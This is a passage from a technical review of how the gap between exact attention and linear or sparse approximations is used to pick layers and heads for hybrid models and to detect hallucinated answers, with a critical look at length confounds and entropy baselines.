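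The published rankings by bypassing and by restoration also disagree sharply about some early layers. On Qwen, bypassing layer 1 damages look-up more than bypassing any other layer, but restoring exact attention there helps the predictions least. On Llama, layer 0 is the most damaging layer to bypass but ranks 26th of 28 by restoration. These early layers apparently do something that every later look-up depends on but that linear attention can also do. Keeping them exact leaves fewer exact layers for the places where exact attention helps more. With only an eighth of the layers exact, the bypass method scored 0.203 on Llama and 0.254 on Qwen, compared with 0.459 and 0.441 for even spacing.

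Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found a similar division of labour in models trained as hybrids from the start. Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has three linear layers for every softmax layer. They gave it a dictionary of eight pairs and asked for the value of one key. Across the models they studied, removing the attention step of the first linear layer cut accuracy to 5% or less, even with all softmax layers intact. But when they replaced the attention in Qwen3.5-9B's whole first block of linear layers with a linear map that processes each token separately, the model still answered every question correctly. The block contributed to this task by preserving the identity of each token.

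A later block of linear layers determined which item the model looked up. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, then copied this block's output at the last position from one run to the other. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the question from the prompt that the output was copied from. In these models, linear attention prepares the query and softmax attention does the look-up. A large gap could therefore at best locate the final step, and treating it as the whole mechanism would leave out the layers that determine what to retrieve.

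Their experiments also suggest why the starting point matters so much in the table. When they removed the block that prepares the query, the softmax layer after it put only 6% of its attention on the right entry, down from 83%. The model still answered every question correctly, because later softmax layers recovered the answer. Linearizing one look-up layer in a mostly exact model may therefore do little visible harm. Li and colleagues ranked layer 0 first when they started from the exact Llama, but 26th when they started from the linear one. Replacing one layer at a time in an intact model is less informative than starting from a linear model.

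### A different surrogate chooses different layers

If some of a model's layers need exact attention, different surrogates should agree on which ones. Li and colleagues repeated their procedure with gated linear attention and compared the two sets of selected layers by Jaccard similarity, the number of layers in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.65 for Llama and 0.54 for Qwen. For sets of nine layers, that is an overlap of about seven layers for Llama and six for Qwen.

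Agreement on most layers is encouraging, but the few layers on which the surrogates differed affected the scores. A Qwen hybrid built with gated linear attention scored 0.692 on RULER with the layers chosen using gated linear attention, and 0.841 with those chosen using gated DeltaNet. On Llama the scores were 0.650 and 0.693. Each surrogate might have been expected to do best with the layers chosen using it. Li and colleagues conclude that the surrogate acts as a "probe" during selection, and that some probes find the important layers better than others.

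The ranking carries over to a different kind of linear attention, which suggests that it contains real information about the original model. The results also mean that a poor surrogate gives a poor ranking. This may be because gated linear attention is so bad at recall that it fails on both easy and hard look-ups, so its failures don't show which layers most need exact attention. In the passkey test by Haller and colleagues, it usually failed even on the shortest texts, where Gated DeltaNet almost always succeeded. But Li and colleagues tested only two surrogates on two models, which is too few to establish what makes a good probe.

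### Keeping ten heads out of 512

Layers are a coarse unit for this question, because an average over a whole layer can hide the heads that matter. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head of a model contributed to the right answer in a retrieval task. Within a layer, a few heads contributed a lot and many contributed almost nothing. They built hybrids that kept exact attention only in the heads critical for retrieval. Such a hybrid, with one exact head for every seven linear heads, performed as well on long texts as a hybrid with one exact layer for every three linear layers.

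In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) disabled the attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell on synthetic key-value look-up. They kept the heads with the largest effects, replaced the rest with state-space heads, and trained the resulting hybrid on 12 billion tokens to imitate the original model. The table shows the hybrid's average scores as a percentage of the original's.

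| Exact heads kept (of 512) | Retrieval-heavy tests | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2 | 101.4 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 101.3 |
| 20 | 95.8 | 101.9 |
| 512 | 98.2 | 103.0 |

Keeping ten heads exact, or 2% of the total, was enough to recover 95% of the original's performance on retrieval-heavy tests. On synthetic look-up alone, accuracy rose from 13.2% with no exact heads to 99.0% with ten. Ten exact heads were also enough in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The choice of heads mattered more than their number. Keeping all 96 heads in layers 1, 6 and 11 exact recovered only 82.1%, while keeping those in layers 4, 9 and 14 exact recovered 95.5%. Layers 4 and 9 contain the two heads that ranked highest on look-up.

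Replacing 502 heads did little harm once the right ten stayed exact, and it didn't lower the knowledge scores at all. This is the best evidence that heads without a role in look-up are easy to replace. It is less clear that the ten form a natural group. Accuracy on the ranking task was 6% without the top head, 15% without the tenth and 18% without the fortieth, so beyond the first few heads the order depends on small differences.

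The state-space heads still helped with retrieval, even alongside 20 exact heads. The researchers tested this by reducing the state-space heads' memory, which should have done no harm if the exact heads did all the look-up. Cutting the memory to an eighth of its size left the knowledge scores intact but lowered the retrieval-heavy scores from 95.8% to 90.0% of the original model's. Cutting it to a sixteenth lowered them to 81.0%.

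Disabling individual heads in the finished hybrid supported the same conclusion. Eleven of the 20 exact heads were critical for look-up, compared with only five of the 492 state-space heads. But one of those five was as important as nearly any exact head, and look-up accuracy fell to 1.6% without it. This head might help prepare queries, like the linear layers in Zeng and colleagues' models, though nobody has examined what it does. The experiments covered only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and the ranking task may miss heads that matter for look-ups with several steps.

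### Heads that retrieve only sometimes

All these rankings assign each head or layer one fixed score. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, instead recorded which heads were retrieving at each token of the answer. They counted a head as active if its largest attention weight was on a token in the needle and the model then wrote that token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active at a time, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once. The active set changed considerably from one token to the next, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.28.

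Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of heads captures retrieval poorly. Across five models, the similarity between the active heads and the 20 heads with the highest average retrieval scores was only 0.18 to 0.46. These values overstate the mismatch because the two sets differ in size. In Llama-3.1-8B, with 13 active heads and a list of 20, the similarity of 0.35 means that the sets share eight or nine heads, so the fixed list contains roughly two thirds of the active heads at a typical token.

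When Lin and colleagues extended the list to 100 heads, the similarity fell to 0.124. They take this as a sign that the active heads don't come from a slightly larger fixed pool. But even if the list contained every active head at every token, the average similarity would be only 0.13, because an average of 13 of the 100 heads would be active. The top 100 heads therefore include almost all the active ones. Retrieval in this model appears to use different heads at different tokens, drawn from about a tenth of the total.

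The rotation still matters for the model's answers. Disabling the heads active at each token did far more damage than disabling the same number of heads from the fixed list. When the researchers disabled 20 active heads at a time, accuracy on the needle test fell from 100% to zero, even though other heads from the fixed list became active in their place. The comparison somewhat favours the active heads, because the researchers picked them for attending to the token the model was about to write.

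They also used the heads to choose which parts of a text a model could see while answering questions that require combining several facts. On Llama-3.1-8B, heads predicted separately for each token scored 0.559, against 0.510 for a fixed set. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed set scored higher, at 0.539 against 0.499.

Averaging the gap over many texts will therefore underrate heads that retrieve rarely. A head that looks something up at one token in a hundred, and otherwise attends evenly, could have a small average gap but a very large one at that token. Measuring the output gap token by token would avoid this problem and let researchers check whether a head's gap rises at the tokens where it retrieves. That would test the view more directly than any ranking of layers.

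### What retraining changes

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers retrained after replacing their attention. Retraining makes sense for building faster models, and *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) defines the goal of layer selection as the best performance after "recovery training". Retraining is a problem for interpretation because other layers can learn to do a layer's work during 700 million tokens of training. The score therefore reflects both what the original model does and what the converted model can relearn.

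Data from retrieval-aware distillation suggest that such shifts happen. In the original Llama-3.2-1B, the second most important head for look-up was in layer 4. The hybrid with 20 exact heads kept two heads in that layer, so this head must be one of them. After retraining, disabling either head still left the hybrid with about 80% look-up accuracy. Neither head met the researchers' threshold for a critical head, but a new state-space head in the same layer did. The hybrid is still good at look-up, but it divides the work among its heads differently from the original.

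*Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) reduces the problem by freezing both the original model and the linear layers during selection. It trains only a gate for each layer, using synthetic retrieval data, to choose between exact and linear attention. The linear layers were already trained separately, but the rest of the model can't reorganize while the gates are being trained.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Lost in a Few Heads*, used a different approximation, sparse attention, in which each query attends to only some blocks of tokens. A fast formula chooses the blocks, for instance by comparing the query with the average of each block's keys. Several models can run with either sparse or full attention on the same weights, so the comparison needed no retraining. On texts of about 64,000 tokens full of similar-looking needles, MiniCPM4.1-8B found the right one 97.1% of the time with full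 attention and 54.1% with sparse attention. Switching three of its 64 key-value heads to full attention raised the sparse score to 97.5%, while switching only the other 61 raised it to 61.8%.

In these three heads, the exact weights favoured the block containing the needle, but averaging the block's keys diluted the needle's key. Zhang and Chen found the same heads in a closely related model using only a local measurement, the amount of attention to the needle that the approximation lost. So a local comparison can locate failed look-ups if it focuses on the tokens the answer depends on, whereas hidden-state error counts every difference equally.

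A head with a small gap may still be doing look-up. Some heads for which the approximate formula already found the needle ranked above these three on the usual retrieval score. The number of failing heads also depended on the approximation. In Qwen3-8B, 18 of 288 key-value heads accounted for most of the loss under one method of choosing blocks. In a version finetuned for another method, which averages the keys of much longer blocks, it took 513 of 1,152 query heads to account for most of the loss, on an easier task.

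The heads that need exact attention can also differ between tasks. Zhang and Chen tested the closely related model on finding the most common words in a long text. Using full attention in every head raised the score from 45.5% to 51.6%, but using it in only the three look-up heads lowered the score to 33.9%. The 6.1-point gap came mainly from other heads, which the search for failed look-ups had not flagged.

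## The view that divergence flags unreliable answers

Many heads retrieve something at only a few tokens, so the gap between a head's exact and approximate attention can change a lot from one answer to the next. If attention behaves differently when a model makes something up, measuring this gap as the model writes could warn that the answer is probably wrong. Researchers call fluent output that is false or unsupported a hallucination, and they have built many detectors for it from attention weights. The detector closest to this comparison uses a crude approximation that gives every token the same weight.

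### Comparing attention with uniform weights

The constant surrogate is linear attention with the feature map φ(x) = 1 for every query and key, which gives every token the same weight. For a head that attends to T tokens, the KL divergence from these uniform weights is log T − H(P), where H(P) is the entropy of the exact weights. It depends on how concentrated attention is, not on which tokens receive it. If a question asks when a treaty took effect and the text contains two dates, a head that puts 90% of its weight on the right date has the same divergence as one that puts 90% on the wrong date and spreads the rest in the same way. The divergence can therefore predict errors only if a model attends more or less sharply when it is wrong. Either seems plausible. Van Dijk starts from the idea that reliable knowledge goes with concentrated attention and uncertainty with diffuse attention, but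 later attributes hallucinations to attention concentrated on misleading tokens.

### One number per head

van Dijk computed the divergence of every head at every token of a model's answer and averaged it over the answer, which gives one number per head. A logistic regression then predicted from these numbers whether the answer was correct. It used a lasso penalty, which sets the coefficients of many heads to exactly zero. The three models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters and wrote one answer to each question.

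The results are AUROC values. An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Task | Questions | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice on common misconceptions | 272 | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 2,000 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
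| HotpotQA | Combining facts from a supplied text | 2,000 | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

All of these are well above chance, and the classifier was always tested on questions it had not seen in training. Some details call for caution, however. The TriviaQA results for Llama and Mistral match to three decimals in AUROC, accuracy and calibration error, including the standard deviations, so one set is probably a copying error. Llama and Mistral had their highest scores on TruthfulQA, the smallest dataset, where the models only had to output a letter and there were more heads than questions. The predicted probabilities on TruthfulQA were also off by 0.20 to 0.22 on average, compared with 0.10 or less on the other datasets.

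The evidence that divergence outperforms other detectors is weak. On HotpotQA, the divergence classifier scored 0.78 with Mistral, compared with 0.71 for a detector called TOHA and 0.70 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. But van Dijk took the TOHA and semantic entropy scores from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025), where the prompts and correctness labels may have differed. The divergence classifier also learns from labelled answers, which semantic entropy doesn't need. On TriviaQA, a published classifier trained on Llama's hidden states scored 0.850, slightly higher than attention divergence.

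### What the classifier might be picking up

To find out which heads matter, van Dijk removed their numbers from the classifier's input and left the language model itself unchanged. The following results are for Llama on TriviaQA.

| Heads used by the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.858 |
| All but the top 10 | 0.853 |
| All but the top 50 | 0.872 |
| All but those in early layers | 0.849 |
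| All but those in middle layers | 0.844 |
| All but those in late layers | 0.862 |
| All, with each head's maximum instead of its average | 0.795 |

Removing the 50 heads with the largest coefficients did not lower the score. van Dijk concludes that the signal is spread over many correlated heads, which seems right, but this doesn't show what the heads have in common. They may all reflect the model's uncertainty, or just the length of the text, which enters every head's divergence through log T. The differences between layers are too small to mean much, because the unmodified score of 0.858 is already 0.023 higher than the main result for the same model and dataset. Only the switch to maximum values changed the score by more than that.

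Another test suggests that much of the signal exists before the model starts to answer. Divergence measured on the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.871 on the answer alone. A classifier trained on 2,000 questions could learn which kinds the model tends to get wrong. That would be useful, but it wouldn't detect anything going wrong in a particular answer.

van Dijk also reports that divergence peaks at factual words, because 73% of the words in the top 1% were named entities. However, 961 of the 1,445 generated words were named entities, or 67%. The top 1% is only about 15 words, of which 11 were named entities where chance alone would give ten. There were five numbers in the whole sample, which is too few to say anything about numbers.

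Wrong answers tended to have higher divergence, especially in the extreme tail, so the model's most concentrated attention was associated with errors. This fits poorly with the original intuition. The classifier can handle either direction because it learns a separate sign for each head, but for the same reason it can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

It is also unclear whether the learned signs carry over to new tasks. Van Dijk didn't train on one dataset and test on another. The lasso never selected the same head on all four datasets, but this may partly be because it often picks one of several correlated heads almost arbitrarily. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* uses a different measure and identifies four heads in Mistral-7B and three in Llama-2-7B that separated hallucinated from grounded answers on all three datasets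 tested.

### The length of the text

An attention head can behave identically on two texts and still have very different divergences. The table shows the divergence, in nats, for four simple attention patterns.

| Attention | Divergence, T = 16 | Divergence, T = 1,024 | Entropy, T = 16 | Entropy, T = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 2.77 | 6.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Even over four tokens | 1.39 | 5.55 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
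| Even over a quarter of the text | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 5.55 |
| Even over the whole text | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 6.93 |

Entropy doesn't depend on text length for heads that attend to a fixed number of tokens, and divergence doesn't depend on it for heads that attend to a fixed share of the text, but neither measure is independent of length for both kinds of head. Dividing the divergence by log T doesn't help much. The first pattern then scores 1 at both lengths, but the second rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the third falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

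A classifier with access to every head's divergence can also infer the length of the text. If a head puts nearly all its weight on an attention sink, its divergence is close to log T, where T is the number of tokens, whatever the text is about.

Length matters if it predicts correctness. In van Dijk's appendix, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.36 on TriviaQA with Llama. Ranking short answers above long ones would give 0.64, though van Dijk treats the 0.36 as a weak reverse correlation. Since 0.64 is far below the TriviaQA result of 0.835, length can't explain most of that result. It could explain part of the extreme tail, because wrong answers were longer and extending a text from 40 to 70 tokens raises the highest possible divergence by 0.56 nats.

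There are no such checks for the other three datasets, and I suspect length matters more on two of them. On GSM8K, the models had to stop after 256 tokens. A solution cut off there would usually count as wrong, so a long answer could be a very good sign of an error. This might partly explain Qwen's 0.945. On TruthfulQA, the number of options varies, and a question with more options has a longer prompt and a lower chance of a lucky guess.

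Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, found that response length alone detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, a popular hallucination benchmark, and 0.74 on MedHallu, a medical one. They controlled for length by comparing only responses of similar length and removing any remaining linear trend, which lowered some detectors' scores by up to 0.28. Their own attention measures still scored between 0.62 and 0.84, so attention can carry information that length doesn't. Average attention entropy captured little of this information, differing by only 0.04 standard deviations between true and false responses on HaluEval.

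The correctness labels can add to the bias. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that AUROC is systematically distorted when a detector's scores and the errors in the labels depend on the same thing, such as length. They found that labels based on word overlap were especially prone to this. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple rules based on answer length rival sophisticated detectors. Van Dijk used string matching for TriviaQA, which should produce the opposite bias, because a long answer has more chances to contain the right string.

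Not every dataset has this problem. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% among its shortest responses to 85% among its longest, but finds no recurring dependence of the uncertainty measures on length. Unlike attention divergence, those measures need not include an explicit log T term.

Controlling for length may not be enough. In *PARALLAX* (2026), Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors, mostly based on hidden states, and found that comparing the answers' wording, without access to a model, scored 0.98 on HaluEval. On RAGTruth, where models wrote their own responses and human experts labelled them, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

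### Where attention goes

A detector can measure whether a model attends to its source, instead of how concentrated its attention is. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied summaries and answers based on a supplied document. For each head, they computed the ratio A/(A + B), where A is the average attention weight on a token of the document and B is the average weight on a token the model had already written. They then combined the heads' ratios with a logistic regression, as in van Dijk's method.

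On passages already marked as true or hallucinated, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 on the task it was trained on. When it was trained on question answering and tested on summaries, or the reverse, it reached 0.82 to 0.85. The work on divergence doesn't include this kind of cross-task test. Transfer was much weaker, at 0.66, when the classifier judged arbitrary eight-token stretches. Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among eight candidate continuations as Llama-2-7B wrote summaries, which raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%.

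The ratio still depends on length, though less than divergence does. A head that attends evenly always has a ratio of 0.5. But if a head splits its weight equally between one token of a 100-token document and one token of the answer, its ratio is 0.09 for a 10-token answer and 0.33 for a 50-token answer.

In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) treated tokens as the nodes of a graph and attention weights as its edges, and trained a neural network on the graph. They proved that the network can reproduce the Lookback ratio. On the same two tasks, judged token by token and with no text shared between training and test data, the network scored 0.75 on both, against 0.72 and 0.74 for a tuned Lookback Lens. Across tasks, neither method was consistently better, and all the scores were between 0.62 and 0.69.

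These detectors may partly be measuring attention sinks. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, scored each token by the average attention it receives from later tokens and gave a classifier the highest few scores from each head. Their method beat other attention-based detectors in most of their tests. The classifier seemed to rely mainly on sinks with large value vectors, which have a strong effect on a head's output. This is a correlation, but it points to a weakness of divergence from uniform weights, which, unlike the output gap, does not depend on the value vectors.

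### More concentrated or less?

Studies have linked model errors to opposite attention patterns. Dahlem and colleagues found that false responses went with overly concentrated attention on HaluEval and overly diffuse attention on MedHallu. Their models read prewritten responses, so this may not hold for text that a model writes itself. But *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) also links hallucinations both to tokens that attend too much to themselves and to diffuse retrieval from earlier tokens.

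More and Pawar (2026) found in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that, on mathematics problems, a high maximum entropy during a solution predicted failure, while a high average entropy predicted success. Long solutions have more chances to reach a high maximum, and the study didn't control for length. Attention features also improved prediction only modestly. On a set of competition problems, they raised the AUROC for a 3-billion-parameter model from 0.58, using output probabilities, to 0.66.

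Averaging over heads could hide some of the pattern. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that, in models that process both images and text, averaging the heads in each layer consistently lowers AUROC, which supports van Dijk's choice to keep the heads separate. It also reports that the direction of the association depends on the conditions, so a simple rule such as "high divergence means a wrong answer" is unlikely to work without labelled examples from the same task. Dahlem and colleagues estimate that their own measures need 50 to 100 such examples.

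### A linear surrogate as a warning sign

No published detector appears to judge individual answers by the gap between exact attention and a linear or kernel approximation. The evidence for this view therefore comes entirely from comparisons with uniform weights and from other attention statistics, and it doesn't show that a better approximation would make a better detector.

Divergence may not distinguish unreliable answers from reliable ones. A failed look-up can leave attention diffuse, which a linear surrogate approximates well, so the gap is small. It can also lock attention onto the wrong token, which produces a large gap, but so does a successful look-up. When a model answers from memory, the text may contain nothing to look up, so a wrong answer need not involve unusual attention. Dahlem and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their near-chance scores on TruthfulQA, though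 the responses there were also very short.

However, the output gap of a linear surrogate depends on the value vectors and on the shape of the whole distribution of scores, so it could contain information that entropy lacks. Researchers could test this fairly easily by training one classifier on the length of the text and each head's entropy, and a second on the same numbers plus each head's output gap. If the second did better on answers of similar length, from a dataset that neither had seen, the output gap would be adding useful information.

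## The view that the gap mostly measures the approximation

A linear surrogate may approximate one layer well and another poorly because of its own design rather than what the layers do. A different surrogate would then lead to different conclusions about the same model. Nobody appears to have published this argument about comparisons of exact and approximate attention, but studies of probes, model conversions and attention statistics together support two objections. The first is that the gap depends on the surrogate, and the second is that simpler measurements may provide the same information about the model.

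### A surrogate that learns the answer

Every kind of surrogate introduces its own errors. Random features add sampling noise, which is worst for the highest scores, and a fixed feature map has the weaknesses of its formula. Training the surrogate removes many of these errors, but a flexible enough surrogate can fit almost any head, so a small gap may only show that the surrogate had many parameters.

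Researchers had already run into this problem with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. High accuracy may mean that the vectors represent grammar, or that the probe identified each word and had memorized its usual part of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model or the probe's own ability to memorize. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and used that label wherever the word occurred. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real grammatical labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy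 on grammar was much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

The control task also changed how the layers compared, and most people would use the attention gap to compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%). But the difference between its accuracy and its accuracy on the control task was larger on the second layer (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0 points).

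Designing a fair control is difficult. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives "love" the same label every time, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. The best way to solve the control task is therefore just to memorize the labels, which makes it unlike any real language task.

As a control, researchers could rotate all of an attention head's keys by the same random rotation, rescale the scores to their original spread, and train a surrogate on the result. The keys would keep their lengths and their angles to one another, but the rotation would destroy the learned match between queries and keys. If the surrogate fitted the scrambled head as well as the real one, its small gap on the real head would be no evidence of what that head had learned to attend to.

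How well an approximation fits can also depend on the texts used to test it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on balanced brackets and on code completion, then simplified the models' internal vectors by clustering and dimensionality reduction. The simplified models matched the originals well on familiar data and less well on tests that required systematic generalization. In some cases they generalized better than the originals, which was also misleading about how the originals behaved. An approximation with a small attention gap on ordinary text could likewise differ more from exact attention on other texts.

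### A good match from the wrong component

In the conversion method of Zhang, Arora and colleagues, each layer applies exact attention to a sliding window of the most recent tokens and linear attention only to the older ones. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) tested how much each part contributes. They converted two models using a 64-token window, then switched off one part at a time without retraining. They repeated the test on a converted model published by the method's inventors. The table gives average scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score about 33.

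| Attention in use | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B (published conversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all exact | 68.26 | 71.32 | 73.01 |
| Window and linear | 65.48 | 67.55 | 71.08 |
| Window only | 65.56 | 66.08 | 71.45 |
| Linear only | 34.78 | 33.55 | 33.96 |
| None | 34.40 | 34.17 | 33.93 |

The converted models kept about 95% of the original scores, and nearly all of that came from the window. Two of the three scored slightly higher with linear attention switched off. The linear part contributed almost nothing, but someone who saw only how closely the scores matched might have concluded that the original models' attention is nearly linear.

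The "linear only" row probably makes linear attention look worse than it is. If the linear part still received only tokens outside the window, as in training, it had no access to the last 64 tokens and no input on a short question. The "window only" row doesn't have this problem, but short questions rarely need distant text, so these benchmarks couldn't show much benefit from linear attention.

Another experiment is better evidence because it concerns how the surrogate learned. Benfeghoul and colleagues trained feature maps for Mistral-7B and tested linear attention alone, before any finetuning. When they trained the linear output alone to match the exact output, the model scored 47.2. When they trained the combined linear and window outputs to match it, the linear part scored only 35.4, presumably because the window output accounted for most of the match.

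The choice of function inside the feature map mattered just as much. With the same model and exact attention weights as the target, a map ending in a softmax scored 46.9 and one ending in an exponential scored 46.1. ReLU scored 36.1 and elu + 1 scored 35.1, barely better than no attention. These scores include errors that build up across layers, so they aren't local gaps. Still, a researcher who tried only ReLU would have greatly underestimated how well linear attention can imitate Mistral.

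Hybrid models do sometimes rely on their linear attention. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that, in two models trained as hybrids from the start, removing the linear or state-space part harmed next-token prediction more than removing softmax attention did. Benfeghoul and colleagues also got converted models to use their linear part by switching off the window for 90% of the first round of finetuning and less often later. The choice of surrogate matters only to a degree, since Li and colleagues found mostly the same layers to keep exact with both kinds of linear attention they tried. The objection is strongest when a study uses one trained surrogate and reports no controls.

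### What entropy already measures

Suppose a gap does reflect something real about a head. It may still be no more than a complicated way to measure how sharply the head attends. For the constant surrogate this is exactly true, because the divergence from uniform weights is log n − H(P). We can also write that divergence as

KL = Σᵢ Pᵢ sᵢ − log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) )

where P is the exact attention and the sᵢ are the scores. When the scores have a small variance σ², the first term exceeds their plain average by about σ² and the second by about σ²/2. The divergence is therefore about σ²/2, half the variance of the scores.

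With four tokens that score 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, half the variance of the scores is 0.015 and the divergence from uniform is 0.017. If the first score rises to 3.6, half the variance is 1.22 and the divergence is 1.03, which is still fairly close. At a score of 8, half the variance is 6 but the divergence is only 1.38, because it cannot exceed log n.

The weight gap of the centred linear surrogate also contains no information beyond what is in the scores. When the spread of the scores is small, the gap is about an eighth of the variance of (s − s̄)². For normally distributed scores this is σ⁴/4, so anyone who knows their variance could predict the gap without running the surrogate.

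Entropy is also cheap to compute. It equals the logarithm of the softmax denominator minus the attention-weighted average score:

H(P) = log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) − Σᵢ Pᵢ sᵢ

For scores of 2, 0 and 0, the entropy is 2.24 − 1.57 = 0.67. FlashAttention already keeps a running maximum and sum for each query, so computing entropy requires only one more running sum, of each exponential times its score. *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (2026) and *Token Radius Attention for Efficient Video Generation* (2026) use this identity to compute entropy without storing the table of weights.

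Entropy may even give the same broad picture of a model's layers as the gap does. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) reports that attention entropy is low in every layer and falls considerably after the first. If a linear surrogate approximates sharp attention poorly, the gap could show the same pattern without adding any information.

The low cost of entropy is no longer a decisive advantage over the weight gap, however. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StreamKL*, wrote a program that computes the KL divergence between two attention distributions in a single pass. It rests on a similar identity,

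KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ (sᵢ − rᵢ) + log Σᵢ exp(rᵢ) − log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

where the rᵢ are the scores behind Q. Five running numbers per query are enough, so the program never stores either table of weights. If every rᵢ is zero, the formula reduces to the divergence from uniform.

### Reading attention while a model runs

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev et al., 2026) adds entropy and other attention statistics to a fast attention program to detect answers that a supplied text doesn't support. A small model reads the text and another model's answer, and the program records the statistics that five published detectors use. It computes entropy, the largest weight and the share of attention on the prompt during the normal pass. It needs a second pass over the scores to compute the total attention each token receives, which reveals attention sinks.

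Collecting all of these from every head of an 8-billion-parameter model added 16% to the running time on 2,000 tokens and 1.4% on 35,000. On one text of 7,200 tokens with a 785-token answer, the program needed 23 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 2.1 gigabytes for the usual method. The program processes complete answers, so it can't yet flag an error while a model is still generating its answer.

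Glassbox, a plugin from Red Hat AI, does run while the model is writing. It is described on the blog of vLLM, a program for serving language models. About every 32 tokens, Glassbox estimates the largest singular values of the table of scores, which indicate whether one pattern or several dominate the table. It multiplies the table by a vector without ever building the table, by applying the keys first and then the queries. The same reordering reduces the computation in linear attention.

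In a demonstration on a very small model with a single prompt, the first singular value of one head in layer 1 stayed about 14 times the second, which suggests a fixed pattern such as attending to the first token. In layer 3 the ratio fell from 12 to 5 as the text grew more varied. When the plugin came out, its developers had not measured its computational overhead or tested whether the signals predict failures.

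### What entropy misses

The best reply to this second objection is that the output gap depends on the values. For the centred linear surrogate, the leading error term is ½ E[(s − s̄)²(v − v̄)], which multiplies squared score deviations by value deviations. Two heads can therefore have identical scores, and so identical entropy, but very different output gaps. In the earlier three-token example, changing one value made the gap about five times as large.

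Tian, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *COBS*, derived a similar formula for sparse attention over blocks of text. If Pᵦ is a block's share of the attention and vᵦ its weighted average value, leaving out a set of blocks changes the output by

(1 / (1 − τ)) Σᵦ Pᵦ (vᵦ − y)

where the sum runs over the omitted blocks, τ is their total share of the attention and y is the exact output. Leaving out a heavily weighted block costs nothing if its average value happens to equal y, which no measure based only on the weights could detect.

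Tian and colleagues' experiments support the reply less than their algebra does. They deliberately ignored the values when choosing blocks, and ranked the blocks by attention weight alone. With exact weights, this scored 0.901 on the RULER recall benchmark with 32,000-token texts, against 0.904 for full attention, so using the values could hardly have improved the score. Their practical method estimates a block's weight from its average key and half the variance of its scores. Together with some other changes, this raised the score of an existing sparse method from 0.300 to 0.820. Score variance, one of the simple alternatives to the gap, was therefore very useful here. But the method computes it separately for each block, while a head's entropy is a single number that doesn't indicate where in the text the attention goes.

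A sceptic can also answer the point about values with another simple statistic, the distance ‖y − v̄‖ between a head's output y and the plain average v̄ of the values. This distance is the output gap of the constant surrogate. It depends on the values and needs no feature map, so a more elaborate surrogate should have to outperform it too.

### A regression that could settle the question

Whether the gap adds anything to these simple measures is an empirical question. The test suggested earlier for unreliable answers, which compares classifiers with and without the output gap, could answer it. For each answer i that a model gives, let Yᵢ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and fit

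log-odds(Yᵢ = 1) = α + β·Bᵢ + γ·Gᵢ

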